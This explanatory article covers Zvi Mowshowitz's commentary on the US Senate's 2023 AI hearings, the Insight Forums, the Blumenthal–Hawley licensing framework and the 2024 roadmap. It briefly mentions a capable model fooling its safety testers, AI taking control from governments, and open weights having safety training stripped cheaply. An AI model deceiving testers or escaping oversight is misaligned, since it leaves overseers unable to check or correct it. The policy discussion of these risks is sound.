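# Zvi Mowshowitz on the US Senate and AI: the 2023 hearings, the Insight Forums and the 2024 roadmap

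## The newsletter, the Senate and the nine Insight Forums

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer on artificial intelligence whose newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, covered the United States Senate's work on AI as it happened. That work began with committee hearings in the spring of 2023. Nine closed-door meetings with invited experts, called the Insight Forums, followed between September and December. The work led to a roadmap for legislation, which four senators published on 15 May 2024. Mowshowitz calls the roadmap the Schumer Report, after Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who convened the forums as Senate majority leader.

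### Mowshowitz's method and starting point

Mowshowitz has been a professional trader, a game designer and a startup founder, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, which has interviewed him. He writes a numbered weekly roundup of AI news, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* puts his recent output at five or more long posts a week. The roundups have a recurring policy section, "The Quest for Sane Regulations", which was also the title of *AI #12*, the May 2023 issue that covered a Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When a bill or official report seems important enough, he reads the whole text and comments on it clause by clause in a separate post labeled "RTFB", an abbreviation for "read the bill" with an expletive added. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, of May 2024, he conceded that the roadmap was not strictly a bill but treated it like one.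 He briefly restated each proposal and gave a verdict. He also looked up some of the bills that the senators cited, and noted that Congress's website had no text yet for one of them. Many of the verdicts are a single line or a joke, but readers can check them against the clauses.

Mowshowitz distrusts regulation on most subjects. In *AI #132 Part 2* he mocked an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, for recycling the usual arguments against rules, but he conceded that those arguments are mostly correct in most contexts. He makes an exception for frontier models, those at or beyond the most capable level yet reached, because he thinks they may kill everyone. When the investor Elad Gil argued that it was too early to regulate AI, and that export controls and incident reporting were enough to start with, Mowshowitz replied in September 2023 that he would agree entirely if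 he had no worries about extinction.

Mowshowitz calls fraud, bias, deepfakes and job loss "mundane harms", and the ordinary benefits of AI "mundane utility". He uses "existential risk" for the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and "catastrophic risk" for mass harm short of that, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

The exception for frontier models is narrow, as Mowshowitz's aside on SB 1047 illustrates. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have set safety duties for developers of very large models. Mowshowitz told small AI companies that they had more to fear from a federal duty to take "reasonable steps" to protect children, because that duty, unlike SB 1047, would apply to them.

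### How the Senate acts on AI

A bill in the Senate normally goes first to the standing committee that covers its subject. The committee can hold hearings, where senators question witnesses in public and on the record, then amend the bill and vote to send it to the full Senate. To become law, a bill must pass both the Senate and the House of Representatives in the same form, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Most bills never get out of committee, often because the chair has other priorities.

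AI fits this division of labour badly because a single model can raise questions of privacy, defence, employment and copyright. In one week of September 2023, a Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had just proposed a licensing framework, held a hearing on AI legislation. That same week, the Commerce Committee took up AI transparency and the Homeland Security Committee took up government purchasing of AI.

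Congress funds a programme in two steps. It first authorizes the programme by passing a law that sets it up and permits spending on it. It must then appropriate the money in a separate law, usually one of the annual bills for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October. An authorized programme can go for years with less money than its law allows, or with none. If Congress misses the October date, it commonly passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends the previous year's funding. The roadmap proposed spending at least $32 billion a year, but when Mowshowitz read it in May 2024, he thought the country would be lucky to get even a continuing resolution that autumn. The roadmap called for emergency appropriations, a label that lets Congress spend outside its usual budget limits, though Congress must still pass a law to provide the money.

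The Working Group was informal and had no official role in this process. Its members were Schumer, Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They could sponsor bills as any senator can, and in October 2023 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, which would have set up a bug bounty programme and required several studies. As a group, they could not amend a bill in someone else's committee or appropriate money. Their roadmap only made recommendations to the committees, whose chairs could ignore any they disliked. The Senate did not vote on the roadmap, and it imposed no duty on any company or agency. Schumer had some leverage as majority leader because he largely decided which bills reached the Senate floor, but that power is most useful once a committee has produced a bill.

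### From the SAFE Innovation speech to the forums

Schumer announced the project on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He called his plan the SAFE Innovation Framework, which stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability. *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’* (Jalonick, 2023) lists Schumer's goals for legislation, including protecting elections from AI-generated misinformation, shielding workers and intellectual property, and promoting American innovation. He also named several dangers, including the risk of being unable to manage the technology at all. Jalonick noted that Schumer's personal role was unusual, since a Senate leader usually leaves the writing of bills to individual senators or committees.

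Schumer argued that committee hearings could not keep up with AI. The technology was changing too quickly, Congress had no long history with it as it had with labour, health care or defence, and even the experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should be asking. He promised to go beyond hearings with "Insight Forums", at which experts would talk to senators and to one another. Mowshowitz, who has little patience with most of what Congress does, agrees with him about the speed. He expects AI to produce threats far faster than Congress can pass laws or agencies can write rules with long comment periods.

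The June speech named ten topics, including "guarding against doomsday scenarios", and the Working Group fitted them into nine meetings. The dates and guest numbers below come from Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Topic | Guests | Some of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum | 22 | Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk |
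| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Marc Andreessen, Max Tegmark, Alondra Nelson |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Daron Acemoglu, officials of five unions |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Arvind Narayanan, the head of Clearview AI |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Two state officials, Google, Microsoft |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Mozilla, Match Group, Color of Change |
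| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | The actors' union, the film studios' association |
| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risks | 17 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Ng |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | Eric Schmidt, the heads of Palantir and Anduril |

Accounts of the series put the number of participants at either "more than 150" or "more than 170". Miller's figures add up to 165, and Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, gives the same total. Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO union federation each came twice, which leaves 163 individuals, so only "more than 150" is correct.

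The guest list drew complaints from the start. About 60 per cent of those at the first forum were well-known figures from large technology companies. The balance improved in the autumn. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. But the 21 guests at the ninth forum came largely from the technology and defence industries, and included two civil liberties groups and one union.

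The closed format drew even more criticism. More than 65 senators attended the first forum, but the organisers barred them from asking questions and kept the press out. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. The objection has force, since no public transcript shows who argued for what. Mike Capps, the head of an AI company and a guest at the seventh forum, defended the format. He told Lazzaro that the senators who came had prepared and wanted to learn, and that without cameras nobody was trying to create a television moment. He saw about 80 congressional staff members taking notes.

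The first forum settled little. Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should play a part in regulating AI, but they disagreed about how. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By late November Schumer was promising legislation in "months, not days, not years". After the last session Rounds told reporters that it was time for the committees to step in and say what interested them, which returned the matter to the committee process that the forums were meant to speed up.

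### The eighth forum

The session closest to Mowshowitz's concerns took place on the morning of 6 December. Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* that it would cover the long-term risks of AI and how to prevent doomsday scenarios. He set aside one hour for the risks, led by him and Young, and a second for possible solutions, led by Rounds and Heinrich. He asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, or surpass even the most capable humans. His agenda also included the release of model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run and alter a model), the push to build superintelligent AI, and the behaviour of advanced systems that interact with less and less supervision. He wondered whether other countries would follow if the United States limited such work. He told the guests that the aim was to discuss all this soberly and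 without causing panic.

He then asked each of the seventeen guests to state, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they gave to a disastrous and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, gave a double-digit figure, though he told Miller that he saw little use in an exact number. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question. He argued that doom depended on what people decided, and that the senators should not treat it like a weather forecast. He also noticed that the several people who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the answer. Others wanted to discuss nearer dangers. Okezue Bell, president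 of the advocacy group Fidutam, held that discrimination and disinformation could grow into an existential threat if nobody dealt with them first.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) he offered four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

- AI has enormous promise and, left unchecked, poses both immediate and long-term risks.
- Competition among open-source developers could help safety, but only if the leading developers adopt a more modular and open approach.
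- Enforceable guardrails must prevent a race to the bottom, for short-term and long-term risks alike.
- Research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government has a role in making sure that it happens in the United States and happens quickly.

The claim of agreement was overstated, since some of the guests had just put the risk at zero. The fourth point is still notable because the leader of the Senate explicitly mentioned existential risk and treated reducing it as partly the government's job.

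### Mowshowitz on the forums

Mowshowitz wrote little about the forums while they were going on. The contents list of *AI #27*, published before the first forum, includes the entry "CEOs to meet with Schumer". After that meeting he gave it a few short paragraphs. He wrote that everyone agreed something must be done but nobody could agree on what, and Miller gives much the same picture. He had no sympathy with the senators who complained about not being allowed to ask questions, and suggested that the complaint was itself grandstanding. The only technical matter he discussed was the release of open models. He argued that anyone who releases a model's weights is in effect also releasing a version without its safety training a couple of days later, and said that making such a version of Meta's Llama 2 took $800 and a few hours' work.

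Mowshowitz was glad that the participants were talking but disappointed, though not surprised, to see no sign that any of them had "noticed we might all die". For the first forum alone, this is a fair reading of the public record, since Miller lists its topics as elections, high-risk applications, jobs, national security and privacy. But he was judging a closed meeting from outside, and Schumer had put doomsday scenarios on the programme three months earlier.

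Mowshowitz's December coverage was thinner and offered no sustained critique of the forums. *AI #41* summarised the statement that Bourgon had submitted for the eighth forum. Bourgon called for domestic safeguards, a global coalition on AI, and an international alliance to confine frontier AI hardware to a fixed number of monitored computing clusters. Mowshowitz gave no verdict on the statement. Later that month, *AI #43* opened its regulation section with a new opinion poll.

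Mowshowitz's often-quoted judgment of the forums dates from May 2024 and was based on the roadmap's list of all nine. He counted existential risk as a topic for "at most a subset of the final two forums", while mundane harms and mundane benefits had each received three full forums. He did not say which forums belonged to which group. His count works if the inaugural forum is left out, innovation, the workforce and high-impact uses count as benefits, and elections, privacy and copyright count as harms. But mundane harms probably took up a good deal more of the series than he allowed. The fourth forum, on high-impact uses, spent half its time on risks. At the third, on the workforce, five of the fifteen guests came from unions, including the head of the nurses' union, who wrote on X that hospitals were using AI to try to deskill nurses and automate their work.

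His phrase about existential risk is accurate if it means one of the last two forums. If it means only part of the time in each, it understates the eighth forum, because Schumer devoted that whole session to long-term risks, even if some guests turned to deepfakes and discrimination. The ninth forum barely covered the subject. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, Schumer named falling behind the Chinese government as the risk for that session, and Miller's list of what the guests discussed is mostly about procurement, recruitment and competition with China.

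Only one of the nine forums, the eighth, was about long-term risks, and it lasted two hours. The first forum lasted six hours and the second three. If all the others ran for two, long-term risks got two hours out of about 23. Miller recorded only two senators besides the four hosts at any part of the eighth forum, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California.

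## The 2023 hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

Months before the eighth forum, senators discussed human extinction in public, in a Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. They held hearings in May and July 2023, and in September they proposed a law that would require a revocable government licence to build or release certain AI models.

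### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Three witnesses testified in May: Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus psychology professor known for his criticism of current AI. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists thirteen senators as present, though Mowshowitz noted that most left before the end.

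In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government combine licensing with testing for models above a capability threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Altman returned to the threshold repeatedly. He wanted to set it by the computing power used in training or, ideally, by what a model can do, so that licensing would not shut out newcomers and open-source developers. Altman gave his fullest answer when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what to do about the possibility that AI might kill everyone. He proposed an agency to grant and revoke licences, safety standards built around tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and audits by independent experts. Mowshowitz thought this was the only clear and crisp answer of the day and the strongest in content, though weaker than he would have liked.

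Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level agency and wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, much as clinical trials test a drug. He and Altman also hoped for an international body. Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and argued that the United States could set standards for others because of its power over the chip supply chain.

Montgomery disagreed with both of them about what to regulate. She asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest uses, and no rules for the technology itself. Mowshowitz thought this meant IBM would restrict mundane utility and do nothing about the danger. He was right that her plan would not regulate the training of models. The rest of his complaint depends on what one thinks the danger is. Someone mainly worried about biased hiring software could reasonably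 think that IBM wanted to regulate the right things.

The best-known exchange of the hearing began when Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, said job losses were his biggest nightmare, and asked Altman for his. In the newsletter, Altman's reply directly follows the question. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Mowshowitz called the reply accurate, except that the harm in question was human extinction. He accused Altman of strategically deciding not to mention that everyone might die, while taking care to imply it to anyone paying attention.

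The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript has a longer exchange. Altman's first answer was entirely about employment. He said GPT-4 would automate some jobs away and better ones would replace them. Montgomery and Marcus then gave their own views on jobs. Marcus added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, that Altman had never said what was, and that the senators ought to find out. Altman talked about significant harm only after that. Mowshowitz did not quote the first answer, remarking only that Altman had "said some things about jobs", but he reproduced tweets that touch on the answer and on Marcus's intervention. Quoting it would have strengthened his case, because the full record shows Altman passing up two chances to correct Blumenthal, the second while another witness was pressing him. The record cannot prove a motive, however, and Altman began his second answer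 by saying that OpenAI had tried to be very clear about the magnitude of the risks.

Mowshowitz also wrote that the opening statements made clear that nobody involved cared about existential risk or was likely even aware of it. None of those statements mentions extinction, and the closest is Hawley's question about whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. But Mowshowitz went too far in suggesting that nobody was aware of the risk. Blumenthal had the sentence about humanity's existence ready for his first round of questions, so he had at least come across the idea, even if he misunderstood it.

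### The charge that Altman wanted to keep out rivals

Critics on Twitter began accusing OpenAI of self-interest during the hearing. A licence costs a rich company little but may stop a small one from competing, so an established company can profit from a rule that appears to burden it. A related worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to police. Dick Durbin, the committee's chairman, said he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation before. Mowshowitz agreed that this was highly unusual, but named Facebook and the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX as exceptions.

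Mowshowitz accepted that people may fairly presume a chief executive testifying before Congress is saying whatever suits the company. He did not think this was the main explanation for Altman's testimony, because Altman had neither a salary nor equity in OpenAI and would die with everyone else if AI went wrong. The economist Robin Hanson objected that people should not judge the proposal by how sincere they think a chief executive is. Mowshowitz agreed in principle, but he thought the motives were worth discussing because critics were already treating Altman's supposed bad faith as evidence that the rules were bad.

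The point about equity is weak, because a person can want a company to win without owning any of it. Mowshowitz himself later undercut the point, writing in May 2024 that Altman was obviously not disinterested and that OpenAI should simply give him shares.

At the hearing, Hawley argued that agencies usually fall under the control of the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress should not just let people sue AI companies. Mowshowitz conceded the point about capture and added that in this case he was "fine with it". He did not explain the remark, but it fits his priorities. A captured agency that protects a few large developers is bad for prices and competition, but he would accept that if fewer companies were racing to build dangerous systems. He saw little use in Hawley's alternative because he thought lawsuits might shut language models down or push developers towards open source,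 where there would be nobody to sue.

Mowshowitz's position rests on an exception he makes for frontier models. He wrote that he too would oppose regulation if there were no risk of AI killing everyone or taking control of the future. He therefore thought that most analogies with other industries supported his opponents. When the physicist Max Tegmark asked whether people who trusted AI companies to regulate themselves would also abolish the Food and Drug Administration, Mowshowitz replied that it would be foolish to treat almost any other technology the way he wanted to treat AI.

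### The hearing of 25 July 2023

The July witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two senior computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the session, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), lists only five senators, but they talked about extinction far more openly than the thirteen at the May hearing. *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk* expresses surprise at how much time the subject took up. The Center for AI Policy (2023), in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, commended the senators and witnesses for a substantive discussion.

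Mowshowitz reviewed the hearing in *AI #22* and called it a clear improvement. Blumenthal now listed extinction and job losses as separate dangers, after confusing the two in May. He asked about kill switches, AI programs that act on their own, and the open release of frontier models. Mowshowitz thought Blumenthal had a long way to go but was actually trying, unlike other lawmakers. He was much harder on Hawley, who spent his first round of questions on whether Google might build Anthropic's model into its services, apparently unaware that Google had its own AI laboratory. He did credit Hawley with one very good question, about what one or two things Congress should do now.

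Russell proposed an agency, along with the power to take systems that break the rules off the market. Bengio agreed and also called for funding for safety research. Amodei stressed testing and auditing, and warned that AI could make biological attacks easier by 2025 or 2026. He also wanted to secure the supply chain for chips and software and to fund research on how to measure what models can do. Mowshowitz called these proposals "not bad at all" and a possible foundation for stronger measures. He had reservations because Amodei had described the long-term risks, including extinction, as only "at least potentially real" and had concentrated on the next two or three years.

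Russell went further than Mowshowitz expected. Russell thought that a company whose system broke the rules should have to prove that it would never happen again or go out of business, and that developers should use only designs they understand. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody can prove this about a large language model, so the standard might amount to a complete ban, which he said might not be the worst outcome. He considered the standard unreasonable for any finite harm and defensible only for preventing extinction.

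Blumenthal concluded from the session that "we need some kind of regulatory agency", as Godsoe quotes him in *US Senate pt. II*. In the same issue, Mowshowitz found that the AI bills then pending in Congress were less ambitious, mostly calling for reports, commissions and staff training. A week later, in *AI #23*, he judged that lawmakers still favoured faster progress on balance and that their efforts to limit harm mostly addressed mundane harms.

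### The framework, part by part

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework on 8 September 2023 as a short outline for a law, leaving details such as exact thresholds to a later bill. An independent oversight body would run the licensing. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would have to register with it, as would companies whose models are used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, look after its data properly and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against regulatory capture.

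Mowshowitz did not assess the framework in his next two weekly issues. Their sections on regulation covered the European Union, the first Insight Forum and the Senate testimony on open models by Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. But he had commented on most of the framework's elements over the summer, and those comments suggest that he would have liked some much more than others. Licences and audits for general-purpose models were close to what he wanted. He had also called incident reporting good and underused, though not a solution to the core problems.

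The senators wanted both the oversight body and private citizens to be able to sue AI companies for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. The framework thus combined the remedy Hawley had preferred in May with the agency he had distrusted. Mowshowitz had by now warmed to liability. In *AI #23* he strongly favoured extensive strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage its product does even if it was not careless, though he said he would think much harder before advising lawmakers. He argued that if a company can afford neither the damage nor the precautions, its product is not worth selling. He also recognised that liability was a limited remedy, because no company, and perhaps no insurer, could pay for what a rogue AI might do.

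The framework would also have clarified that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. Mowshowitz had mocked an earlier Hawley bill on the same point because he thought AI companies had no such protection to lose. But the courts had not settled the question, so a clarification would have had some use.

The framework's national security section called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that grossly violate human rights. In May, Mowshowitz had asked whether China might accept audits, or physical tracking of its chips, in return for access to the best ones. That would use chips to bargain for a safety agreement, whereas the framework aimed to withhold them.

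The remaining two parts covered transparency and the protection of consumers and children. Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and incidents. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI, and companies would have to mark deepfakes. Consumers would have control over how their personal data was used, and generative AI for children would face strict limits. Anyone facing an important decision made with AI would be entitled to notice and human review.

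Mowshowitz would probably have liked these parts least. When Russell proposed a right to know about AI in July, Mowshowitz approved only if it did not mean clicking through endless disclosures. He had also attacked a bill by Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, that would have required federal agencies to give notice of automated decisions and offer human review. He expected AI to play some part in almost every decision soon, so he compared the notices to website cookie banners and the appeals to a "procedural cluster bomb". The framework would have extended similar duties to private companies.

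### Small firms, prematurity and free speech

The worry about small firms is a partly valid objection to the framework as written. Altman had proposed a threshold high enough to spare them, which works for general-purpose models because they cost a great deal to train. But it would not help the second group of licence holders, since a company with a modest facial-recognition product would need a licence whatever its size.

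Any threshold is also a crude measure of danger. Several proposals used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In May 2024 Mowshowitz endorsed Helen Toner's view of this figure. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought it made no sense as a mark of extreme risk but worked fairly well for finding models beyond the current frontier, which deserve a closer look because nobody yet knows what they can do. Mowshowitz had asked critics for a more accurate or less burdensome test, but the only reasonable alternative he had heard was to have no test.

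Other critics thought licensing was premature. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that fears about future models had little basis in reality. Mowshowitz replied that the failure of today's models to help build a biological weapon is little evidence about later ones. Altman said in May 2024 that any detailed rules would be wrong within twelve months. Mowshowitz thought this might be true but drew the opposite conclusion, that the government should first make sure it could see what developers were building. This is a good argument for registration and testing, but a weaker one for giving an agency the power to refuse permission before anyone knows what the tests should look for.

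Mowshowitz also encountered a constitutional objection to licensing. On the day of Altman's first testimony, he saw several people argue that AI is speech, and that requiring a licence to release it would be prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. He answered a version of this argument a year later, when discussing SB 1047. He wrote that publishing the code that trains a model may be expressive, but that running that code or sharing an array of numbers is different. He expected the courts to agree, and preferred to find out early if they did not.

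### Models, uses and conduct

Mowshowitz gave his clearest reasons for licensing in May 2024, in the week when the roadmap appeared. He was responding to the policy writer Dean Ball, who had sorted proposals for AI law into three kinds:

| What the law regulates | How it works | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Officials oversee and approve frontier models | Needed once models are sufficiently advanced |
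| Uses | Separate rules for AI in schools, policing, insurance and so on | Quite possibly worse than nothing |
| Conduct | Fraud, theft and murder stay illegal, whatever the tool | Probably better than nothing, and fine for current AI |

The witnesses of May 2023 fit this scheme well. Altman wanted to regulate models and Montgomery wanted to regulate uses, while Hawley's plan to let people sue comes closest to regulating conduct. Ball favoured regulating conduct, and Mowshowitz agreed with him that regulating uses does a lot of damage. Both used the EU's AI Act as their example, because it banned some harmless and useful abilities of a new OpenAI model in schools and workplaces.

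They disagreed about loss of control. A law on conduct works by threatening punishment after the event, so it needs an offender whom the state can still punish. Mowshowitz argued that if a government let AI systems much more capable than people come into existence without restriction or oversight, and only then forbade them to do harm, it would soon find that it was no longer in charge. Rules for uses fail for a similar reason, because they assume that people still choose where to deploy a system. Once such systems existed, he thought, a state could hope to keep control only through highly intrusive surveillance, and even that would probably fail. He therefore wanted the law to apply earlier, when a company trains or releases a model. He also wanted a light-touch law on conduct for the AI of the time, because the two address different problems.

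The argument is sound if such systems are possible and developers cannot reliably control them, as he had claimed a year earlier. Ball's approach makes more sense to anyone who expects AI to remain a tool under human control. But licensing has a weakness even on Mowshowitz's premise. In *AI #22* he argued that testers cannot show that a model capable enough to threaten humanity is safe, because it might also be able to fool them. An agency that based licences on tests would have the same problem. For the most dangerous models, it would have to refuse a licence without proof that the model was dangerous, or demand a kind of evidence that nobody yet knew how to produce.

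### Altman's reversal and the return of licensing

Altman's support for licensing weakened in stages. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, he still expected the world to need an international agency, but he suggested that regulation start only with models costing perhaps $10 billion or $100 billion. A year later, at a Senate hearing on AI competitiveness, he called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, according to a summary quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (2025). Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, he said he did not think it was necessary, though it could help. He later called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

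Mowshowitz saw this as the final form of a "pivot to jingoism and opposing all meaningful regulation". He complained that Altman was behaving as if AI had no major downside, not even unemployment, which Altman had discussed at length in 2023. Mowshowitz himself wanted the institute to set standards. He quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who recalled that the earlier hearing had been mainly about how to rein in AI.

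Neither side of the 2023 argument easily explains the reversal on licensing. If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to keep out rivals, it had no obvious reason to drop the idea once it was larger and richer. But Mowshowitz had explained Altman's testimony largely by a shared interest in survival, and that interest had not changed by 2025. A simpler explanation is that Altman told each Senate what it wanted to hear, which is close to what Mowshowitz had said about the exchange on jobs.

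In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bill would bar developers from deploying such a model without taking part, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It is narrower than their 2023 framework, since it leaves out facial recognition and similar products. It is also milder in one respect, because developers would have to submit to testing but would not have to pass before releasing a model.

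By 2026 the executive branch had developed what Mowshowitz calls an ad hoc licensing regime. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, Congress would instead have decided in advance which companies needed permission and on what conditions.

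## The roadmap's spending and its rules for ordinary harms

The roadmap that the four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published in May 2024 proposed no licensing and no new regulator. Its most concrete request was for Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation, and to reach that level "as soon as possible". On ordinary harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, the senators mostly asked committees to consider whether the country needed new laws.

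### Where the $32 billion came from

The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired. Peterson (2021) reported in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* that the commission urged the government to double non-defence spending on AI research every year, reaching $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026, and then to keep it at $32 billion a year.

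Actual spending was far below the commission's levels. Agencies spent about $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, and only about $1.8 billion of that went to work with AI at its core, according to *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024). Spending caps for the next two years made a large increase through the regular budget very difficult, so the senators asked for emergency appropriations to fill the gap of roughly $29 billion a year. They noted that everyone at the second Insight Forum supported the commission's levels. That is weak evidence for the figure, because the guests included university researchers and an executive of the chipmaker Micron, who could all hope to receive some of the money.

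Mowshowitz complained that the senators had apparently turned a three-year increase to $32 billion a year into an immediate demand for the full amount. He joked that at this rate the country would be spending a trillion dollars in 2031. The joke does not fit the commission's plan, which levels off in 2026, but the complaint about timing is fair because the senators gave no dates of their own. Some press coverage understated the request. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, reported it as $32 billion over three years, but three years at the roadmap's annual rate would cost $96 billion.

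### How Mowshowitz sorted the list

The senators listed twelve priorities for the non-defence money. The table shows the main ones, with Mowshowitz's verdicts.

| Item | What the money would pay for | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Research across agencies | Basic science, usable government data, trustworthy AI | Very good |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Model testing, the AI Safety Institute, building repairs | Very good, and badly needed |
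| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Software and staff to enforce export controls | Worth doing |
| Government services | New computer systems, AI to find inefficient rules | Good value even if done badly |
| "Grand Challenges" | Ambitious research goals, with prizes among the methods | A good way to fund research |
| National AI Research Resource | Shared computing and data for researchers in all 50 states | Probably pork |
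| Advanced manufacturing | A test bed for discovering new materials | Probably not a job for government |
| High-end chips | Research on design and manufacturing | Torn |

Mowshowitz was most enthusiastic about spending that would help the government understand and use AI. The AI Safety Institute, a small part of NIST, tested advanced models, and he thought much of the government's real safety work happened at NIST. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips can be exported and has to catch violators. He also wanted agencies to use AI for routine work.

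Mowshowitz saw good arguments for and against government support for domestic chip production. Better hardware speeds up the development of more capable AI, which he fears, but the United States depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, and he valued the American lead over China. He did not try to talk the government out of this support because he did not expect anyone to succeed.

Mowshowitz expected aid to small businesses, and efforts to spread the AI industry around the country, to waste money. But most of the small-business proposals were not on the $32 billion list. The senators asked agencies to do more outreach, supply test data and clarify that a federal loan program covers business software. None of this need cost much, and Mowshowitz thought the loan program change was probably an improvement. In that part of the roadmap, he most liked the proposal for a report on laws that hold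 back innovation and competition in AI, to be written by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. He only wished the senators had also promised to repeal those laws.

Mowshowitz's most important complaint was that the roadmap gave no dollar amount for any item. He could approve of nearly every item and still not know how the money would be divided, since chips alone could take most of the $32 billion and leave NIST with very little.

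He did not mind that the senators had no plan to pay for the programme. He expected any reasonable version to pay for itself through economic growth, and added that official budget forecasts assumed almost no gain from AI. These are separate arguments, because economic growth from AI would make $32 billion easier for the government to afford, but much of the extra tax would come in without the programme. Federal taxes take roughly 17 per cent of national output, so the programme itself would have to add nearly $190 billion a year to output to cover its cost. That is hard to reconcile with his view that a good part of the list would accomplish little.

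CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* makes a better case for the spending. It argues that companies invest too little in early research, such as work on privacy, cybersecurity and the inner workings of models, because much of the benefit goes to others. Mowshowitz accepted this argument for safety research, but he thought the market already provided plenty of incentive for most other basic AI research.

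### The Wall Street Journal and two mistakes

The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Pork Barrel Arrives* (2024) was the best-known attack on the spending from the right. Schumer had said AI was hard to regulate because it was changing too quickly, and the editors asked why Washington then needed to subsidize it. They cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that private American investment in AI would reach $82 billion the following year, more than twice China's. They wrote that government is "a poor allocator of capital" except when it funds pure research that companies will not do.

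Mowshowitz largely agreed. He mocked Schumer for comparing a possible $50 billion of Chinese investment with no American investment, as if private money did not count. He made exceptions for safety research, the government's own use of AI, and adapting laws to it. But he objected to the editors' suggestion that the money could buy the Navy a lot of ships, because he expected AI to make new ships obsolete. He also said that "a bunch of that $32 billion" was directly for defence or government services.

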